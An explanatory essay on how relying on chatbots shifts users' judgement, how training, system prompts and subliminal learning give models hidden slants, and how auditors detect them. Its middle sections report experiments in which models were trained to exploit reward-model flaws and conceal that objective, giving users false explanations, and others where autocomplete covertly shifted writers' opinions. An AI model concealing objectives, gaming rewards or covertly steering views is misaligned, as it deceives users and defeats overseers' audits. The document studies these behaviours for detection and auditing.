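# How Relying on Chatbots Shifts Users' Judgement, and How Model Bias Can Be Detected and Contested

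## What evaluative judgement is and how it can pass to a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them to write letters, summarise documents, get advice and compare options, often outside work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data in which more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are not about work. Most of these requests require some judgement of quality. Summarising a document involves deciding what matters less and can be left out, and recommending an option involves ranking it above others by some standard. That standard may come from the user or the model. Researchers study whose standard prevailed, whether the user's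 own standards changed, and how anyone could tell if the model's standards are biased.

The term "evaluative judgement" comes from research on universities. Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues (2018), in *Developing evaluative judgement*, define it as the "capability to make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others". A person needs to understand what good work of a given kind is and apply that understanding to the piece in front of them. Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday sonnet. The model can follow the rules of rhyme and metre, but the person who asked has to decide whether the poem works. That person doesn't need to be able to write a sonnet, because, as Boud, Dawson and colleagues (2018) note in *Creating an agenda for developing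 students’ evaluative judgement*, a learner can judge work well and still be unable to produce good work.

A criterion is a standard people use to judge something, such as clarity, originality or fairness, together with the weight they give it. Novices tend to work through explicit criteria one at a time. According to Bearman and colleagues, experts often judge a piece as a whole and cannot break their verdict down into separate criteria. This makes evaluative judgement harder to study, because a questionnaire about someone's criteria will miss some of what guides their choices.

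### Handing over the task, the verdict or the criterion

A woman applying for a job at a housing charity has two drafts of her cover letter. One is plain and describes a single project in detail, including what went wrong. The other is smoother and answers every point in the advertisement. If she asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in both and then chooses between them herself, she has handed over a task. If she asks which draft gives the more honest picture of her experience, she has handed over the verdict but still chosen the criterion, honesty. If she asks only which draft is better, the answer has to rest on some view of what makes an application good, and she has not supplied one.

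The boundaries are unclear in practice. A request to cut the letter to one page assigns a task, but it also leaves the chatbot to judge which sentences deserve to stay. "Honest" could mean free of false claims or frank about failure. She can also take back the choice of criterion by reading the chatbot's reasons, disagreeing and sending the plain letter anyway.

People seem to care about the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict itself. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three automated advisers replied to each dilemma. One argued from the participant's own values to the option those values favoured, one reached the same option for reasons the participant ranked lower, and one started from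 the participant's values but reached the opposite option. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite conclusion. It received 40 per cent of selections, about ten percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their conclusion. That preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. The share of choices in which they wanted no adviser rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting the adviser act on their behalf. The study measured which advisers people preferred, not how the advice affected them, and the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire.

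Wheeler and colleagues found a similar reluctance to give up the final decision. They surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task for the user. They concluded that delegation combines execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Respondents were often content to leave much of the execution to the AI while keeping oversight or the final decision.

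People who make the final decision may have less control over it than they seem to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers, borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still approve the decision. If the applicant asks a chatbot for three opening paragraphs and picks her favourite, she makes the final choice, but only among the three it gave her.

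### Three findings that need different evidence

Suppose the applicant sends the smoother letter because the chatbot recommended it. She may still think the plain one is better and have deferred because she was in a hurry. If so, the model's criterion decided the result while her own did not change, which is substitution. To find evidence of substitution, researchers can first compare letters by people who used the chatbot with letters by people who did not, or who used a model with a different leaning. If the letters differ in the way the model's criterion predicts, that criterion influenced them. But the letters don't show what the writers thought, so a researcher who claims that the writers' standards stayed the same has to measure those standards too.

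She may instead have come to regard smoothness as a mark of a good application. To detect a shift, researchers can ask her to rate letters that the chatbot had no part in, and compare her ratings with those of a control group that did the same work without it. They need the control group because half an hour spent on cover letters might change anybody's taste. Random assignment matters too, since people who choose to use chatbots may differ from people who avoid them. A single measurement at the end of the session can show that judgement shifted, but not how long the shift lasted. A temporary shift in the user's judgement appears during or just after use and then fades.

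A lasting shift is a change that remains when the chatbot is no longer in use. To show one, researchers must measure the judgements people make without the chatbot days or months later. If those people kept using it in the meantime, the result is ambiguous, because researchers can't tell new influence from influence that persisted. The applicant can end substitution by stating her own criterion or closing the program, but neither would undo a lasting shift.

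Two complications apply to all such studies. First, some users have no settled criterion for a chatbot to displace. Jones (2026), in *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output*, describes this as a conundrum for teachers, whose students need judgement to use chatbots well but are still acquiring the knowledge it depends on. A first-time applicant may adopt the first standard she meets. Second, this kind of loss is easy to miss. Lodge, de Barba and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future*, a resource for Australian universities, warn that students who delegate evaluation lose chances to practise it, and that research tends to measure improvements more than possible losses.

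The other complication is that the control group may already be influenced by AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, question whether a human baseline free of that influence still exists. Participants who work without a chatbot in an experiment may have used one for years. If so, the comparison measures only the effect of one more session, which could be much smaller than the effect of regular use.

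### Slant and baseline

A slant, or bias, is a model's systematic tendency to favour one view, option or criterion, measured against a stated baseline. The term does not in itself imply blame. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat bias as "deviation from a standard" and point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their example, a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh may show no statistical bias relative to driving in that city, but it is biased relative to driving across the United States. Developers might even skew training data on purpose, making a system depart from present-day statistics to meet a moral standard.

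Suppose the applicant's chatbot recommends smooth letters over plain ones nine times in ten. If experienced recruiters do the same, the chatbot has no slant relative to expert opinion, but it has a large one relative to public opinion if the general public splits evenly. It might also pass a paired-prompt test for equal treatment, in which a tester asks the same question twice with one feature changed, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. Yet it leans heavily towards smooth letters relative to the applicant's own earlier preference for the plain one. All four statements can be true together, so calling the chatbot biased is unclear without saying which standard is being used.

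Researchers face the same choice in political studies. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' votes on parliamentary motions with the recorded votes of parties whose positions experts have rated. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate the neutrality of articles in the two encyclopedias. The auditors had to define neutrality for the models because the concept "admits many interpretations". Their definition followed Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia, so they repeated the ratings on 100 pairs of articles without the definition.

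Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that neither the zero point of a political test nor the spread of public opinion is neutral in itself. They propose asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. The neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, chosen from the answers for which no alternative would raise one score without lowering the other. A refusal to answer can fail this test even though it favours nobody, because both sides may dislike it. Because the test measures approval, it suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts, and Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues accordingly.

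The user's prior view is also an imperfect baseline. As Boud and colleagues stress, all human judgement is subject to beliefs, assumptions and biases, so moving away from the prior view can be an improvement.

### How standards get into a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The collection is full of reviews, arguments, advice and praise, so the model learns patterns of evaluation along with grammar and facts.

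In preference tuning, which comes later, people or a model of their preferences rate answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's model to give more answers of the kind that rate highly. This can also amplify leanings the model already had. A high rating shows that someone liked an answer but, as Park and colleagues observe, does not necessarily capture the values behind the preference.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company can use it to set the chatbot's tone or how it handles contested questions, and can change it without retraining the model.

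All three affect the default, which is what a model says or recommends when the user has not asked for a particular view. The applicant who asks only which letter is better gets the default. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that users who treat such answers as neutral information may take on values they never chose.

### When deference is reasonable

People rely on doctors, lawyers and reference books without following all the reasoning, and they are usually right to. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone when it is much better placed to reach the truth on some subject and can help that person reach it. Many people treat calculators this way, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many now trust generative AI in the same way, including to assess job applications.

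The main argument for deferring to an adviser is the adviser's track record. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 70 per cent, with independent errors. When the two of you disagree, the adviser is right about four times in five. Giving weight to your own opinion will then tend to make your answers less accurate, and some philosophers conclude that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons altogether.

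Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems can be authorities but rejects the view that users should entirely replace their own reasons with a system's verdict. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. The system also gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that a human expert is out of their depth. And a user who abandons her own reasons for an unexplained verdict has no other reasons to replace them. Lange argues that people should defer by default to a system of proven reliability unless the question lies outside the domain in which it has proved itself, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He thinks few current systems qualify, because they would need sustained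 accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when one of these exceptions applies.

The track-record argument also works only when someone can check the answers. An applicant can check which letter wins more interviews, so a chatbot could earn deference on that question. Whether she should present herself as polished or as frank is harder to score. People reasonably learn criteria from others, since standards of good work are largely shared within professions and other communities. But deferring to a chatbot for that reason assumes that its criteria match the community's, which has to be tested with evidence.

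For Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, relying on an AI adviser becomes delegation when someone adopts its recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Asking for background information does not count. They note that clients can challenge human professionals and hold them to account, whereas a chatbot may give a single opaque answer with no professional liability behind it. The difference is one of degree, since readers can't question a book either, and a user can at least ask a chatbot for the opposing case. The difference in responsibility is sharper. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines proper delegation as transferring responsibility and accountability along with the task. An applicant who lets a chatbot choose her letter does not transfer either, so she alone bears the result.

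How often people delegate in this sense is unknown. Most of the studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review record intentions, willingness or self-reported use. In older research on automation, people sometimes gave extra weight to advice because it came from an algorithm, and sometimes abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that the task is to find where delegation occurs rather than assume it. They also acknowledge that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional, so it has to be compared with what those people would otherwise have done.

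They suggest watching what users do when a recommendation conflicts with their earlier view, with expert advice or with an alternative the researcher has presented. They would also look at how long users deliberate, whether users search further or seek a second opinion, and whether users are willing to justify the decision in their own words. They predict that, in some domains, repeated exposure to confident AI advice will raise the share of choices that follow it and reduce independent searching. Stable or increased deliberation would count against this prediction.

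## How training gives a chatbot preferences that its users cannot inspect

Whether it is reasonable to defer to a chatbot depends partly on where its criteria came from, and users have few ways to find out. The applicant who asks which of her cover letters is better can only read the reply and ask follow-up questions. Auditors call this black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) contrasts it with two fuller kinds. A company that builds a product on another firm's model has grey-box access, which means it can read the system prompt and the conversation logs. White-box access, which normally only the developer has, covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data and the training procedure.

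Even a developer can't tell from a model's weights whether it favours smooth letters. The developer has to test the model's behaviour or use research tools to interpret its internal activity, and by then several stages of training have shaped it.

### What the pretraining text favours

If most cover letters in the pretraining data are smooth, the model will tend to write smooth ones. But if career advisers in that data often present plain letters as examples of good writing, a request for an excellent letter may well produce a plain one, even if plain letters are rare in the data.

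Text that merely describes a chatbot can also shape how a model behaves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*, so that researchers could compare ways of finding those behaviours. They made some of the models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 invented documents about a fictitious model called PRISM-4. The documents reported tests in which PRISM-4 had shown some habit, such as flattering users. When the researchers told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it showed the habit too. This is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because the researchers started with a finished model, but models learn from documents in pretraining too.

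A chatbot's developer chooses and filters the training data and can search it, but nobody can read all of it, and tracing an answer back to particular texts is difficult. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now filter pretraining text for other models, so an older model's preferences in writing can influence which texts a newer one is trained on. Users of the leading chatbots do not see the data or how it was filtered, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies less open about their training data.

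### Raters and the instructions they follow

For preference tuning, a developer typically pays people to compare answers using written guidelines. It then trains a reward model to predict their choices, because the model can score far more answers than people can. Its scores depend on who wrote the guidelines, the raters' own tastes and how well the model learned to predict the raters' choices. For example, a guideline that favours complete answers would help a job application letter that covers every point in the advertisement.

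For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. These raters often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. Reward models, and language models acting as judges, matched the human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current training methods tend to assume everyone shares one notion of quality.

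The developer can see the guidelines, the individual ratings and the reward model's scores, and it knows whom it hired as raters. Users see at most a thumbs-up button or an occasional request to choose between two answers, and they can't tell how much that choice will count. Approval is also an imperfect training target, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

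### How a mild preference becomes a strong default

If a developer trained only for high reward, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p₀ for the starting model's probability of giving an answer, p for the tuned model's probability and r for the reward. Training then maximises

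average r − β × average of ln(p/p₀)

with both averages taken over the tuned model's answers. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets how heavily movement counts.

The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best p with ordinary calculus. It differentiates the expression with respect to each answer's probability, requires the probabilities to add up to one, and sets the result to zero:

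r − β × (ln(p/p₀) + 1) + constant = 0

Rearranging gives ln p = ln p₀ + r/β + another constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the standard result:

p is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β)

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. It also underlies direct preference optimisation, a popular method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

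Suppose raters prefer smooth letters to plain ones 55% of the time. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the odds of raters preferring one answer to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward, so the reward gap here is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Dividing this gap by β = 0.1 gives about 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4. If the two styles were equally likely before training, the odds of a smooth letter are therefore about 7.4 to 1 afterwards, which means the chatbot writes one about 88% of the time.

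Put more simply, tuning raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the starting odds by the result. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Smooth to plain after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 to 45 |
| 0.5 | 60 to 40 |
| 0.1 | 88 to 12 |
| 0.05 | 98 to 2 |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At lower values it exaggerates the split, because training maximises the average score and a smooth letter scores slightly higher every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on these grounds that the pressure to narrow comes from maximising reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. In the example, moving from an even split to 88 to 12 raises average reward by about 0.077 and incurs a penalty of about 0.033. Writing only smooth letters would raise average reward by 0.100 but incur a penalty of 0.069, for a smaller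 net gain. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to write only smooth letters.

An applicant who asked this model for three separate drafts would get three smooth ones about 68 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent before tuning. She could easily conclude that people normally write cover letters this way. The raters' 55 to 45 split in favour of smooth letters could mean that every rater was nearly indifferent, or that 45 per cent of them firmly wanted plain letters. Both cases produce the same pooled ratings and the same tuned model.

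The result also depends on the starting model. If it had been four times as likely to write plain letters as smooth ones, the same tuning would raise smooth letters to only about 65 per cent. If raters had no preference between the styles, tuning would not change their relative odds. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that answers earning equal reward keep their original proportions. A default can therefore come from the pretraining text without any rater having endorsed it.

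The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that the letters differ in nothing else that affects reward, and that training runs until it reaches the best possible balance. It also assumes a fixed reward scale and a fixed β, though *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The 88 per cent is therefore only an illustration. A user couldn't estimate the figure for a real chatbot without knowing the ratings, the reward scale and β.

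### Evidence that tuned models narrow and converge

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had models simulate populations of people and measured how much the simulated individuals varied. Models that had gone through preference tuning generally showed less variety than counterparts trained only to follow instructions, though there were exceptions. No model matched the variety of real people. Because the study compared counterparts, it provides fairly direct evidence that preference tuning reduces the variety in a model's responses.

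Jiang and colleagues studied more realistic requests. They took 100 open-ended queries from real conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers per query from each model and report detailed results for 25 models. To measure similarity, they used software that converts each answer into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are, with a maximum of 1. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

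A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. This accounts for much but not all of the reported similarity, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows how much human writers would have repeated one another.

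A later test only partly reproduced the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had asked for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues put almost the same request to 15 newer models and found one very large cluster and many small ones. Of these answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, as did 90.2 per cent of a set of answers that Jiang's team shared with them. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, so this example overstates how similar the answers generally are.

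They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The applicant may therefore get a more distinctive letter by changing her request than by giving the same request to a second chatbot. Jiang and colleagues could not tell why rival models resemble each other, because companies keep their training details private. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

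### Specifications and training data that models write

Some developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A developer can give such a document to human raters, or have a model use it to write and grade training answers. Users can compare a chatbot's answers with the published document, but they can't see the training examples or how the developer settled cases that the document leaves open. For example, an instruction to "be helpful" leaves open whether a frank letter is more helpful than a polished one.

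Feng and colleagues observe that models now write training data, label preferences and judge outputs, work that people used to do. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a developer can read the training data a model wrote and still miss the model's slant.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the cat prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often answers cats, even though the lists contain only numbers.

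In the original study, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning steps instead of numbers, according to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extended the finding to models that process images. Scientific American reported that students of a "misaligned" teacher, one that gave malicious answers, also became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

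Researchers still dispute the mechanism. One proposal is that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely to appear in the teacher's lists. Another is that the preference is passed on through the rare places in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits. Nief and colleagues cite work in which hiding those digits from the student removed the effect. Under either proposal, the signal probably depends on quirks of a particular model, and the effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model.

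The effect can be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves named wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, close to an untrained model's 9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training a small added component and leaving the original weights unchanged. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect.

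Feng and colleagues disagree, though they also found a large difference between the methods. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully retrained student named cats 3 per cent of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA component did so 87 per cent of the time. But full retraining also passed on the trait when they used far more data. Penalties that kept the student close to its starting weights made the transfer stronger, so developers can't assume that such penalties will keep out a hidden preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that these constraints favour simple solutions, and that copying the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce its numbers.

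Feng and colleagues also studied a version closer to preference tuning. A teacher with a biasing prompt scores pairs of answers in an existing dataset, and the researchers keep the pairs where the prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the answer the dataset marks as preferred. A student trained on these pairs can pick up the bias, even though the teacher only scored the answers and did not write them.

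In another variant, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and its preference can pass to a different kind of model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links this transfer to requests on a broad range of subjects. However, later work found subtle traces of the preference in this variant's data, which people and language models could often spot by reading it.

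In all these experiments, researchers planted a trait on purpose and then tested for it, so the results don't show that any commercial chatbot picked up a slant this way. But they show that a developer can't rule out a slant just by reading the training data, and may also need to know which model wrote or selected the data. Users can't see the data or tell which model was involved.

### The system prompt

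A few sentences in a system prompt made those teacher models prefer cats, which shows how easily a company can change a model's preferences. If the applicant uses a chatbot on a recruitment website, the website's owner may have told it to favour short letters or recommend a paid review, and the applicant would see the advice but not the instruction.

Some companies publish their system prompts, as xAI began doing for its chatbot Grok in 2025 after an unauthorised edit changed its answers. A published prompt shows the company's instructions but not the preferences the model learned in training. The prompt can also affect whether those preferences appear. The wolf preference mostly appeared under one system prompt and nearly vanished without it, so someone testing a model under one prompt may miss a slant that users encounter under another.

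### A search for a hidden objective

The applicant could also ask the chatbot why it prefers smooth letters. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied how much questioning can reveal when a model has learned to conceal the answer. They trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models to get high scores, whether or not this served users. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they made up 52 flaws and taught the model about them. One was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish.

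The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing the flaws. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to make it exploit those flaws. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to the weights and a sample of the training data uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies through an API, and it did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

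Some of the successful techniques exploited gaps in the training that taught the model to conceal its objective. The model concealed the objective when it wrote as the assistant, but sometimes revealed it when it wrote the user's next message. An ordinary chat window doesn't let people make the model write the user's messages. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label, and found features that were active when the model pursued its objective.

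The result is striking, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The team that failed may have been less skilled or less lucky than the three that succeeded. Those three had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The data also contained unusually clear evidence, because the researchers had planted the objective by training the model on documents that described it. A preference learned from millions of ratings would not be described in the data.

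Later work addressed some of these limits. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to success. Anthropic cautions that the agents might do worse on a new game because it developed them on this one.

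Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B using direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. The new model also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as particular tricks. In one example conversation, a user asked why the model had written a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before concealment training, the model replied that the format came from a bias in the reward models. Afterwards, it said the format was a personal habit that it found helpful, an explanation the user would have had no reason to doubt.

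Even having the model write the user's message stopped working on this version. Marks and colleagues had reported that this method revealed something about the reward models' flaws in 1.2 per cent of samples, and that a related method did so in 11.4 per cent. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero.

### What chat, training data and model internals can reveal

Testers can measure many kinds of slant through chat alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access. In one, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. Asking more questions and analysing the answers with a larger program helped much more than seeing inside the model, because the gap shows up in the answers. The study used small classifiers rather than chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to a paired-prompt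 test. A tester who already suspects that a chatbot prefers smooth letters can measure that preference by submitting enough letters.

The harder part of finding a hidden bias is often knowing what to suspect. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each *AuditBench* model to an AI investigator, which questioned it and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The investigator reliably spotted flattery and self-promotion, which show up in everyday answers, but narrower slants were harder to find. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only in conversations about specific laws, and in one version of that test the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the scepticism in 8 of 16. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits relying on a model's outputs succeeded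 much more often when the model tended to state its planted bias.

Chat-based testing improves when the tester controls more of the format. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the hidden-behaviour model continued as plain text, outside the usual exchange of messages. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent, higher than with any tool that examined the model's internals. The test differed from the one that Anthropic's API-only team failed, so the two results need not conflict. The *AuditBench* investigator had ten guesses and no training data to search. It was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and it often used its tools badly. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations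 and then had the strongest concealment training.

Inspecting a chatbot's training data can show where a preference came from, which its answers alone cannot show. This worked well in Anthropic's game, where documents spelled out the objective. It would help less with a preference that built up from many small rating decisions, and it can fail completely, as it did with the number lists.

Access to a model's internals helps most when its answers mislead. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) added a component to the replicated model that stays off while the model answers. It then switches on and uses the model's internal state to review the answer. The component flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a planted flaw and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the clean ones. The model itself had admitted to none. A separate model that read only the text caught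 46.1 per cent, so some of the flaws were visible from outside, perhaps because unexpected chocolate is easy to notice. A preference for smooth letters would look less odd. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), one model answers questions about another's internal activity. Researchers used this method to recover facts that models had learned to deny knowing.

Lie detectors for language models can depend heavily on the cases used to build them. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors for four open models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 100 example conversations with access to one of the model's internal layers averaged 0.92, slightly better than detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without that access. With full access and the most data, they reached 0.99, but the average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. An auditor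 who doesn't know what kind of concealment to expect therefore can't rely on the 0.99 figure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers of the leading systems often have only API access, granted at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals, training data and source code is highly limited. Developers don't see everything either, because users and outside researchers encounter behaviour in everyday use that may never appear in a controlled test.

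## Writing with a biased autocomplete

Autocomplete is the most direct way for a model's bias to enter what people write. Many email programs and word processors show a suggested continuation in grey when the writer pauses, and the writer can press tab to accept it. Someone who would never ask a chatbot what to think about the death penalty might still accept half a sentence about it. A team led from Cornell University has tested whether biased autocomplete changes what people write and the opinions they report afterwards.

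### The first experiment, on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 US adults replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had slanted for or against social media. They placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. That alone didn't keep the suggestions slanted, because when participants argued firmly for the other side, the model continued their argument. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences the model then suggested supported the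 intended view.

Another 500 people judged the opinion expressed in each sentence of the finished posts. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the model. Haste explains some of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes.

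In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The assistants moved survey opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations and written opinions by about 0.5. Some of the slant in the posts may therefore be substitution, meaning that the writers never came to hold the view themselves. The comparison is rough because the survey figure comes from a single question and the writing figure from judges' ratings of sentences.

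Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, and even those recollections differed depending on which assistant they had used. The published experiment also covered only one topic, although *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team found a similar effect when it repeated the experiment with another topic.

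### Five more topics and an earlier measurement

In March 2026 most of the same team published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs and includes an interview with Williams-Ceci.

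In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated questions to make the survey's purpose harder to guess.

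In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so the experiment did not rely on participants' memory of their previous views. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the autocomplete continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

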